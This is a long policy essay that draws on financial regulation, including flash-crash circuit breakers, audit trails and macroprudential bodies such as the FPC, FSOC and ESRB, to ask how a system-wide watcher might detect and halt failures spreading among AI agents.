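At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) explains that the software halts trading when stop-loss orders, which are investors' standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, are about to push the price more than six points outside its recent range. Six points was then a little over half a percent of the price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to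 rise, and no official had taken any part in stopping the fall. Schapiro (2010), in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, said that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about 90 seconds.

Many individual shares recovered more slowly. Dealers' programs had paused because prices were moving strangely, and some orders to sell at the best available price met only "stub quotes". These are placeholder offers, sometimes of a single cent, that dealers post to meet a duty to always quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, briefly fell from about $40 to a cent. Investors were still trading against stub quotes at 2:50, several minutes after futures began to recover, so the pause in futures trading, if it worked at all, worked only in that market.

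About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, so a sale at 55% below it was not cancelled.

### Two regulators and many sets of records

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Traders treat an index future and the shares behind it as near substitutes, and the crash spread from one agency's markets to the other's within minutes. The steepest part of the fall lasted four and a half minutes. The two agencies had already set up a joint committee, and its first task was to review the crash. Their staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the final report after 147 days.

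The main reason for the delay was the data. The E-mini traded on one exchange, which had records of every account. But more than 19 billion shares had traded that day across many markets, and each market collected data in its own way. Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that regulators' technology was often as much as two decades behind that of the firms they oversaw.

The exchanges had also responded to the fall in different ways. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares to give buyers time to arrive, but sellers could send their orders to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. The preliminary findings did not settle whether this softened or deepened the fall. Two exchanges had stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, as the rules allowed when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to reply. Both precautions were reasonable for a single exchange,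 but they had the same weakness as a halt on one AI platform, which leaves agents free to carry on elsewhere.

### The dispute over the cause

The agencies' final report put the $4.1 billion sale at the start of the chain of events. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, disagreed the next day. It described the sale as a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract, and pointed out that the company sold more than half of it while prices were rising. The agencies' figures support the last point, since the company had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But the share of the day's trading is not very informative, because it doesn't reflect how fast the company sold. The sale took 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

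*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko and colleagues, cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of American financial advisers blamed the crash mainly on high-frequency trading and overreliance on computers. The researchers used the futures exchange's records of every E-mini trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts into six groups by trading behavior. The high-frequency firms had traded on 6 May as they had on the three days before, in large volumes and with small holdings. The paper concludes that these firms did not cause the crash, though their response to the heavy selling made the price swings larger.

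The most important finding for oversight of AI agents is probably that the same high-frequency trading behaviour that was harmless from Monday to Wednesday helped to deepen a crash on Thursday. A supervisor looking for a high-frequency firm whose program was behaving unusually would have found nothing.

Almost five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a crime called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Such orders make other traders think many people want to sell, and on 6 May his orders at times made up a fifth or more of all offers to sell E-minis. But he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. His orders may have weakened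 the market, but they cannot explain much of the crash by themselves.

The exchange's software halted trading without determining why the price was falling. A watcher who had to know the cause before acting would still have been waiting years later.

### How circuit breakers and price bands work

A circuit breaker can act this quickly because somebody has already chosen what to measure, where to set the limit and what to halt. Market-wide breakers had existed in the United States since the crash of 1987, but the fall on 6 May did not reach even their lowest threshold.

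In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for single shares. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, every exchange paused trading in it for five minutes. One mistaken trade could therefore halt a healthy share. In 2012, the SEC approved a better design called "limit up–limit down", which its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes for investors. Software takes a share's average price over the past five minutes and blocks any trade too far above or below it. For most large companies, the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes.

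The price band handles both errors and real changes in value. An error usually goes away within 15 seconds, because someone corrects the order or a better offer arrives. If bad news has made a company worth 20% less, the pause gives buyers and sellers time to find the new price.

The SEC also changed the market-wide breakers. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. These breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and every exchange stopped at the same time.

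Breakers can also worsen a fall, because traders who see a halt approaching may rush to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced breakers that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. They closed the markets twice in the first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the breakers that evening.

### How the bands misfired in August 2015

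American share prices dropped sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in China. The price bands halted trading 1,278 times that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that all of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* includes an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in ETFs. This is more plausible, because trading in some ordinary shares also halted. On either figure, trading in the affected products halted more than three times each on average.

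The problem was how the software chose its first reference price of the day. It normally used the opening auction price, but if nobody traded in that auction, it used the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. According to the SEC, the exchanges later found that this midpoint was often skewed, and that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction.

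Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share. On a frightening morning, the best opening bid might be $30 and the lowest offer to sell $42, so the midpoint is $36. If the band just after the opening is 10% either side of that midpoint, nobody can pay more than $39.60. A buyer who offers the correct price of $40 cannot trade, and the software halts trading in the fund because its price is returning to normal.

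The halts then interfered with one another. Dealers work out what an ETF is worth from the prices of the shares it holds, and they trade those shares to limit their losses on the fund. When some of the shares had halted or not yet opened, dealers could not confidently price the fund or protect themselves, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that the exchanges made the problems worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

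The ICI, which represents American fund companies, agreed with exchange leaders that the trading rules, rather than the design of the funds, were at fault. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence about opening prices supports it. In July 2016, the exchanges began to use the previous day's closing price when a security had no opening trade. This correction to one formula took almost 11 months, even though the system already had a single regulator and good data.

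### The consolidated audit trail

Circuit breakers act only during a crash. To learn afterwards why one happened, the SEC wanted a single record of every order for American shares and options. Schapiro proposed this consolidated audit trail 20 days after the 2010 crash. Each order would carry an identifier from the moment a customer placed it, through every change and on every exchange it reached, and firms would report most of these steps in real time.

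The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 but dropped real-time reporting, so firms could report the next morning. It approved the exchanges' plan for the database in November 2016. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

The resulting database is useful for investigating a crash, but regulators get the complete data too late to stop one. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains that they receive the corrected record, with the steps of each order linked together, five trading days after the trade. The database also leaves out futures, which the CFTC regulates. If the 2010 crash happened again, the database would show in detail how it spread through shares, but not the futures sale that came first.

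It has also cost far more than the SEC expected in 2016. The SEC estimated then that the central database alone would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, almost four and a half times as much. InvestmentNews' *SEC renews push for stock-tracking system to find causes of market disruptions* gives an early official estimate of $4 billion to build the system and $2.1 billion a year to maintain it, but that included brokers' costs of reporting their trades.

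Most of the increase came from the growth in trading. The database took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. Cloud computing for it cost $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million events. Storing a record of automated activity is therefore cheap per event, even if the total is large. The exchanges, brokers and SEC have fought mainly over who should pay and how much the government should know about individual investors.

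| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The SEC allowed cheaper processing and storage of some options data, which saved about $30 million in the first year |
| July 2025 | A federal court struck down the funding plan but put its ruling on hold |
| September 2025 | The SEC relaxed rules on linking orders quickly, correcting late records, searching the data and storing it |
| January 2026 | The SEC ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth |
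| March 2026 | The SEC let the exchanges delete data more than three years old and stop linking orders by the next day unless it asked |

Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group brought the court case. By November 2025, that year's budget had fallen to $188 million. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) puts the savings from the March changes at another $50 million to $70 million a year.

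Some of these cuts remove little that would help an investigator, but losing older data could matter. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. With a three-year limit on keeping data, much of the evidence in a similar case about shares might be gone by then. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC in June 2026 not to dismantle the system any further. According to an SEC fact sheet (2026), the exchanges have already retired older audit trails, so regulators could not simply go back to them.

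The SEC now wants to run the database itself. In an August letter, its chair said the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). Under the formal proposal, which followed in November, the SEC would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, Congress would pay, and brokers would report much the same data as before (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

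### The Treasury market in October 2014

On 15 October 2014, prices swung just as strangely in the market for US government debt. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the yearly return they offer a buyer, fell by 0.16 percentage points and then came back. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points but, as the law firm Proskauer notes, closed only 0.06 points below where it had opened. The yield had moved over a wider range on only three days since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement, and there was no such announcement this time.

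The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC examined the event together. The Federal Reserve's *Release of joint staff report on October 15, 2014* (2015) describes how they used confidential data from both the bond and bond futures markets, so they could see both sides of the link between a market and its futures, which had divided the regulators in 2010. The work took nine months, and the agencies' report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), found no clear single cause.

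This is a mixed result for people who want sector regulators to coordinate. The five agencies worked well together and did not argue in public about whose problem it was. They also found gaps in their data, and since 2017 brokers have had to report their trades in Treasury bonds. But all of this came long after prices had recovered.

The Treasury market also recovered without a pause in trading, so the E-mini futures might have turned round at 2:45 in 2010 even without the five-second pause. The same software had paused E-mini trading several times before, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. Researchers could compare what happened after those pauses with what happened after equally steep falls that didn't quite trigger one.

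### What ten minutes can cost

The value of a fast response depends on how quickly a failure grows. If a fault starts in 10 AI agents and the number affected doubles every minute, it reaches 10 × 2^t agents after t minutes, as long as plenty of agents remain unaffected.

| Time until someone halts it | Agents affected |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 11 |
| 1 minute | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 320 |
| 10 minutes | 10,240 |
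| 15 minutes | 327,680 |

In 2003, the Swiss grid operator took about ten minutes to telephone its Italian counterpart. Half of the 10,240 agents fail in the last minute of a delay that long, so a watcher who acted one minute sooner would spare 5,120 of them. Slowing the fault down is just as useful. If it doubled every two minutes, 320 agents would be affected after ten minutes, the same number that the faster fault affects in five.

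In practice, a watcher does not know when the first ten agents fail. If the alarm sounds only when 1,000 have failed, more than six and a half minutes have passed. If people then need three minutes to agree on a halt and carry it out, the fault reaches 8,000 agents. With an alarm at 100 agents and the same three minutes, it reaches 800. The more sensitive alarm would also give more false alarms. The exchange can still set a tight limit because a needless five-second pause does traders little harm. A central body would have to be much surer that something was wrong before shutting down a model for an hour.

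Many failures between AI agents would move more slowly than this. If companies exchange stock figures once a night, an error can spread from one company to another only once a night. Even if the number of affected companies doubled every night, ten doublings would take ten days, and regulators could deal with the fault by telephone. But as Nagaraj and Lee argue, a halt cannot undo a transfer or deletion that is completed instantly. The dispute is about failures that develop over seconds or minutes.

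### What could take the place of a price

For the E-mini, one number, the price, summed up the problem, and one exchange could stop all trading in the contract. Shares trade on many exchanges, but each share still has a price, and the rules make every exchange pause together. AI agents in hospitals, shops and power companies have neither a common price nor a common exchange, and the possible substitutes all have large gaps.

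| What to measure | Who could halt the agents | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes in the requests that agents send to a model | The model's provider | Agents on other models, and wrong answers to ordinary requests |
| The number and value of payments that agents make | Payment networks | Failures that involve no money, such as a wrong hospital schedule |
| The share of agents' actions that somebody later cancels or corrects | Each organisation, on a common signal | Anything that nobody has noticed yet |

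The last of these comes closest to a common unit, since refunds, rebooked appointments and rejected orders are all corrections. It is also the slowest, because a patient may not discover a wrong appointment for a week, whereas a price changes as soon as traders react.

The Bank of England has raised the nearest official idea, though only for finance. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said the Bank's simulations could explore the idea, but she did not propose a rule.

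If a fall in prices triggered such a halt, it would add little to existing circuit breakers, whether or not AI caused the fall. If a fault in an AI model triggered it, somebody would have to diagnose the fault during the crash. After the 2010 flash crash, two agencies took almost five months to reach a diagnosis that others still dispute. Halting only the agents that use the faulty model would be less disruptive, but it would require a current list of those agents and a way to stop only them.

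A pause also helps a market because lower prices attract buyers, and a few seconds can be enough for some to appear. Other systems may not recover this way. Malicious instructions spreading from agent to agent will continue to spread when the pause ends, and a bad model update will still be bad. For failures like these, a halt limits the damage while engineers look for the cause, which could take hours.

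Stopping trading for hours costs money, but stopping hospital scheduling or electricity for that long could kill people. Breeden asked whether the most important banks should have completely separate backup systems, or ways for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged for its banks in 2022. She was thinking mainly of cyber attacks, but the same preparations would make it safer to halt AI agents, because whoever gave the order would know that essential services could continue without them.

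### Timing the response

Nobody knows how quickly failures would spread among real AI agents or how long each kind of watcher would take to stop them, but a drill could measure both. Several companies could connect copies of their agents in a closed test network, and the organisers could plant a harmless fault, such as a marked message that each agent passes on to the agents it deals with. They would record how long the number of affected agents took to double, when each watcher noticed the fault, and when the last agent stopped spreading it. The organisers could test sector regulators, a central team and the platforms' automatic limits in turn, without announcing when the fault would start.

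If the fault doubled every few hours, people could handle it, and the choice between regulators and a central body would depend on other things. If it doubled every minute and the people in charge took ten minutes to respond, only automatic limits would be fast enough, and officials would do better to spend their time setting them beforehand. The organisers would also have to test each proposed limit on several months of ordinary records, to count how often it would have stopped a hospital's or a bank's agents when nothing was wrong.

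## Does a body with a system-wide mandate act? The record in finance

Automatic limits help only if someone sets them while everything still seems to be working. They impose burdens immediately, and if they succeed, the public never sees the failure they prevented. Finance has had bodies with the job of setting such limits for about fifteen years. Their record is the best available evidence on whether a system-wide watcher for AI agents would use its powers when it saw a risk.

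### Before and after 2008

Three authorities shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain before the 2008 crisis. The Financial Services Authority supervised individual firms. The Bank of England had to look after the whole system but had few powers over firms, and the Treasury controlled public money.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It raised most of its money from investors instead of savers, and when those investors stopped lending in August 2007, it could not replace them. The next month its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority later admitted that it had supervised the bank poorly, but even supervising one lender very well would not have revealed how many others relied on the same investors.

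Governments responded by creating macroprudential bodies. Their job includes acting before a risk causes harm, as Foulger explained in the Bank of England speech *The SWES* (2024). Britain, the United States and the European Union gave their bodies very different powers.

| Body | Who decides | Where its information comes from | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Policy Committee (FPC) | Thirteen members: Bank of England officials, outside experts, the head of the FCA and a non-voting Treasury official | Data that the Bank and the regulators collect from firms | Can order the regulators of banks and financial conduct to use certain tools |
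| US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) | Ten voting members, mostly heads of regulators, with the Treasury secretary in the chair | Members' own data, and a research office that can demand more from financial firms | Can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision |
| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | EU central bank governors and the heads of European authorities | Mostly totals from European and national authorities | Can issue warnings, and recommendations that authorities must follow or explain why not |

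The British committee has used its influence over banks fairly readily. In June 2014 it had regulators limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of each lender's new loans. In July 2025 it let individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the whole industry stayed near that level, which only works if somebody can see every lender's figures. When the pandemic reached Britain in March 2020, the committee removed an extra capital requirement it had imposed in calmer times, so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

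The European board can only persuade countries to act. In 2016 it warned eight countries about rising house prices and household debt. Three years later it judged that six of them still had not done enough and sent them formal recommendations. The board saw the risk early and followed up, but each country decided how much to do.

### The American power that fell out of use

The American council can designate a single company for stricter supervision. Designation can bring capital and liquidity rules like those for banks, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. It has not designated a company since.

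MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble, as the council's own guidance required. The judge also ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new president.

The council released the other three companies between 2016 and 2018. Before its release, GE Capital had sold more than half its assets, which made it much less dangerous. Designation probably gave it a reason to shrink, so the power to designate was useful in at least one case. The council also designated eight financial market utilities, such as clearing houses, in 2012, and all eight have kept their status.

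The rules for using the power have since changed with the party in the White House. In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities first, through existing regulators, and to designate a company only if that failed. It would also weigh the costs and benefits of each designation. In 2023 it dropped both requirements, as Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) describes. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach, according to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes a new "off-ramp" that would let the council tell a company how to reduce its risk and avoid designation.

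The off-ramp is sensible, since a company that becomes safer needs less supervision. But Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal as a whole would make the path to designation longer and narrower. The proposal came after the US Chamber of Commerce and groups representing fund managers had asked the Treasury to repeal the 2023 rules.

A central body for AI would face the same argument about costs. Suppose designation costs a company $200 million a year and halves the chance of a failure that would do $50 billion of damage. If that chance is 1% a year, designation prevents $250 million of expected damage a year and is worth its cost. If the chance is 0.6%, it prevents only $150 million, which is less than it costs. Nobody can tell 1% from 0.6% for a company that has never failed. A strict cost-benefit test would therefore favour inaction in many of the cases the council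 exists to deal with, but without any test the council could burden companies on a hunch.

An activities-first rule would also return most AI risks to sector regulators, who would each examine the activity in their own field. The council could not designate a specialist AI developer anyway, because the law covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities.

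### The pension funds of September 2022

Britain's committee faced its hardest test over liability-driven investment (LDI), a little-known part of finance. Many British pension schemes owe fixed payments decades ahead, and they used LDI funds to match those payments. These funds borrow money to hold more British government bonds (gilts) than they could otherwise afford.

Suppose a fund has £100 million of capital from pension schemes, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. Its holdings are three times its capital. If gilts lose 20% of their value, the holdings fall to £240 million. The debt is still £200 million, so the capital falls to £40 million and the holdings are six times the capital. To get back to three times, the fund must either get more money from the pension schemes or sell £120 million of gilts, half its holdings.

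On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Gilt prices fell, and LDI funds had to find cash. Pension schemes could not always supply it within days, so the funds sold gilts. This pushed prices down further and forced other funds to sell. Yields on 30-year gilts, which rise when prices fall, went up by well over a percentage point in less than a week.

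Responsibility for the funds was scattered:

- The Pensions Regulator (TPR) oversaw the schemes. Its job was to protect members' pensions, and from that point of view LDI looked prudent.
- The FCA supervised the British companies that managed the funds.
- Many of the funds had their legal home in Ireland or Luxembourg, whose authorities supervised them.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervised the banks that lent to them.

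The FPC was the one body in Britain with a duty to look at all of this together. In 2018 it examined borrowing outside the banks, reported that pension funds and similar investors seemed to have enough liquid assets to withstand a sudden one-point rise in interest rates, and called for closer monitoring. The committee had identified the right weakness four years early, but it tested that weakness against too small a shock and did not get anyone to require larger reserves. It could order the FCA and the PRA to use certain tools but could only make recommendations to TPR.

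Fund managers themselves eventually warned the Bank that several funds were about to run out of capital. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days, or £65 billion in all. It bought £19.3 billion. Prices recovered, the funds used the time to raise money, and by mid-January the Bank had sold all the gilts at a profit.

The European board's timing was similar. The board published its first general warning about the EU's financial system on 29 September 2022, the day after the Bank stepped in. It had adopted the warning a week earlier, too late for authorities to act on it before the British crisis.

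The FPC moved quickly after the crisis. In March 2023 it recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, on top of a margin for day-to-day movements, and that TPR's remit include financial stability. Both changes would have been useful in 2018. The episode suggests that a system-wide body can find a problem well ahead of time and still lack the authority, or perhaps the confidence, to insist on a remedy until the damage is visible.

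### Asking fifty firms the same question

The Bank wanted to find the next such problem before it happened. In June 2023 it launched a system-wide exploratory scenario (Bank of England, 2024), the first of its kind in the world. Ordinary stress tests measure whether each bank could survive a shock and mostly leave out how other firms would respond. Central banks' models of the whole system include those responses, but only as simple assumptions. The Bank instead asked about 50 firms what they would do.

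The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and over 90% of the LDI market. The Bank gave them a scenario in which a geopolitical shock hit markets for two weeks and a hedge fund defaulted. Each firm reported its losses and its planned response. The Bank then combined the answers, worked out how they would affect markets and went back to the firms in further rounds.

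The most useful finding was that many firms planned to raise cash by borrowing more from banks through repo (short-term loans secured on bonds), but the banks said they would generally tighten their terms and refuse extra loans in such a crisis, even though they had the capacity to lend. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £2 billion, and the banks are willing to lend £8 billion in total. A supervisor who checks one fund at a time might accept each plan as realistic, but together the funds are £12 billion short and will probably sell bonds to make up the difference.

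The exercise also found that the market for sterling corporate bonds could suddenly run out of buyers. Some of the selling would come from pension schemes raising cash to keep LDI funds well above their new regulatory buffers. Those buffers, introduced after the 2022 crisis, had made gilts safer but could shift some of the pressure to corporate bonds. TPR, which checks that schemes can top up their LDI funds, would have had little reason to ask who would buy the bonds they sold.

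This is good evidence that a system-wide watcher can learn things that sector regulators would miss. The Bank says its insights into how firms interact "would not be apparent from sector-specific analysis alone". The evidence would be stronger if a real crisis had tested the findings, because firms may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

The Bank also acted on what it learned by developing a facility to lend directly to insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds in a severe gilt crisis, and in 2025 it consulted on making the repo market more resilient, according to Finextra's *Bank of England seeks feedback on measures to boost the resilience*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) describes a second exercise, on private markets.

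The exercise took 17 months to study a two-week hypothetical scenario. That is acceptable for pension funds, whose investments change slowly, but a company may replace the model behind an AI agent several times in that period. An exercise on AI agents would have to run much faster, perhaps by giving the scenario to copies of the agents as well as to the people in charge of them.

### Reaching the suppliers

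Macroprudential bodies were created to watch financial firms, but many of these firms now depend on the same technology companies, which no financial regulator used to supervise. Britain and the EU have extended their oversight to the most important suppliers. These regimes are the closest existing precedent for overseeing developers whose AI models many organisations share.

Britain was slow to bring the financial sector's critical suppliers under direct oversight. The Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from suppliers since 2017, and from cloud companies in particular since 2018 (HM Treasury, 2024). In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. But the rules applied to no companies until the Treasury designated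 the first "critical third parties" in July 2026, five years after the committee's conclusion.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

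The EU acted sooner, through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities first collected these registers to count how many firms relied on each supplier. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical.

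| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The three European financial authorities |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| What overseers can do | Set resilience rules for the services that finance relies on, demand information and give directions | Demand information, inspect suppliers and recommend changes |

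Some of the designated companies also develop or sell AI models. But in Britain, oversight covers only the services that matter to financial stability, so designating Google's cloud business does not bring all of Google's AI under supervision.

The European authorities can fine a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but not one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier's service, but this threat becomes less believable as banks grow more dependent on the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports further doubts about how much control the authorities would have over American cloud companies, even when some of their European subsidiaries are on the list. In January 2026 British and European regulators agreed to cooperate in overseeing these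 suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

The regimes have already produced useful data. The first annual DORA report traced a third of technology failures at financial firms to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In Britain, a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that mattered most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

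At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the DORA criteria for oversight in future, though no one gave a timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps to direct oversight under the act, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework.

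### "Wait and see"

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, had already accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury in January 2026 of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted AI-specific stress tests and, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes, called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

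The Bank rejected the charge. In a letter the committee published in April, Breeden pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and its simulations of whether AI agents would herd, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). The FPC had judged on 1 April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that this could change rapidly. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, gave the Bank some credit but said that the Treasury's powers over suppliers were "sitting unused".

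Simulations are a reasonable response when agents still do little of the trading, and a rule written too early might restrict the wrong thing. But simulations only inform a decision, and the history of cloud oversight shows how long the decision can take. If 2% of essential financial services depended on one AI model and the share doubled every year, a five-year process that started now would finish when the share was 64%. If the authorities wait until the dependence is dangerous before they begin, they will almost certainly act too late.

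By early December the Treasury had met half of the MPs' demand by designating major cloud companies, the first of them three months after Hillier's complaint. It had not designated any specialist AI developer. The FPC could not designate suppliers itself, because in Britain only the Treasury has that power.

### Advice from Europe and the FSB

The European board's scientific advisers have gone furthest in analysing AI as a risk to the whole system. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank eleven features of AI that could make financial crises more likely or more severe. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, ahead of dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models, excessive trust in AI, and speed. This ranking somewhat weakens the case for solving the problem with more monitoring.

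Cecchetti and colleagues also describe how an AI failure in another sector could quickly become a financial crisis. If an AI system that ran a power grid or telephone network failed, payments and trading might stop. They point out that the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' reach, and that current rules mostly protect individuals and shield firms from legal liability.

Their remedies nevertheless stay mostly within finance. They propose adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening circuit breakers, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI providers and users bear some of the losses they cause. Supervisors would also need more staff and better technology. These proposals are sensible for banks and funds but would do little to stop the failure on the grid. The paper is also advice to the board, so unlike a formal recommendation, it does not oblige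 any authority to respond.

International bodies have also been cautious. When the FSB (2026) published Bailey's letter warning G20 ministers about frontier models, it said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". In November the European Central Bank advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Each of these bodies has recognised the risk, but so far they have responded with research, advice and requests, and none has placed a binding requirement on an AI developer.

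### What finance has that other sectors lack

Even the better parts of this record may overstate how well a future watcher of AI agents would perform, because financial authorities have advantages that such a watcher would lack. Mehta's design borrows heavily from bank regulation but could not reproduce those advantages.

Finance's greatest advantage is a central bank that can create money. In 2022 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had underestimated the danger from liability-driven investment funds, regulators had not acted on it and the funds were hours from collapse, yet the Bank repaired the damage within about two weeks. A lender of last resort can limit the harm when regulators fail to prevent a crisis. If hospitals' scheduling agents all failed, no authority could create more nurses or restore the appointments that patients had missed. The closest equivalents would be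 spare staff, paper records and agreements to borrow capacity from neighbouring hospitals. These would be limited, and somebody would have to arrange them beforehand.

Capital has a similar limit because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, it can replace only money. A regulator could instead require hospitals to keep spare capacity, such as enough trained staff to run the most urgent clinics by hand for two days. But it would need a different standard for couriers and another for power companies, and it could not combine the results into one measure of how well prepared the economy was.

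Financial supervisors also work with accounts that follow common rules. If a fund owes a bank £200 million, the debt should appear in both sets of books, so a supervisor who sees only one side still has a good idea of the other. But when a courier's AI agent relies on a retailer's stock figures, neither company normally records the connection in its accounts. DORA's registers of contracts partly fill this gap, and other sectors could be required to keep similar ones. Contracts show who supplies whom, but they show little about what would happen if the service started to give wrong answers.

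Legislators gave the financial bodies their mandates after a crisis in which millions of people lost their jobs and homes. Although people still remembered the crisis well, the American council stopped designating companies within five years of its creation. A body set up to prevent failures between AI agents before a large failure had happened would start with less public support, and the companies it wanted to restrict would be at least as rich as MetLife.

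### Counting warnings and actions

Crises attract attention, so a few famous cases could give a misleading picture of these bodies. Researchers could instead list every specific risk the three have described in published reports since 2011. For each risk, they would record whether the body had the power to act, whether anyone acted, how long that took, and whether the risk led to harm. They would also have to list the crises that no report had mentioned.

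Suppose 30 of 40 warnings (75%) were followed by action within two years when the body had binding power, but only 12 of 40 (30%) when it did not. That would suggest that a body watching for AI failures needs the power to give orders. But the gap could also arise because legislators may grant power mainly over risks that are easy to control. Researchers could partly correct for this by following the same risk before and after a change in the law, such as Britain's 2023 change for cloud suppliers.

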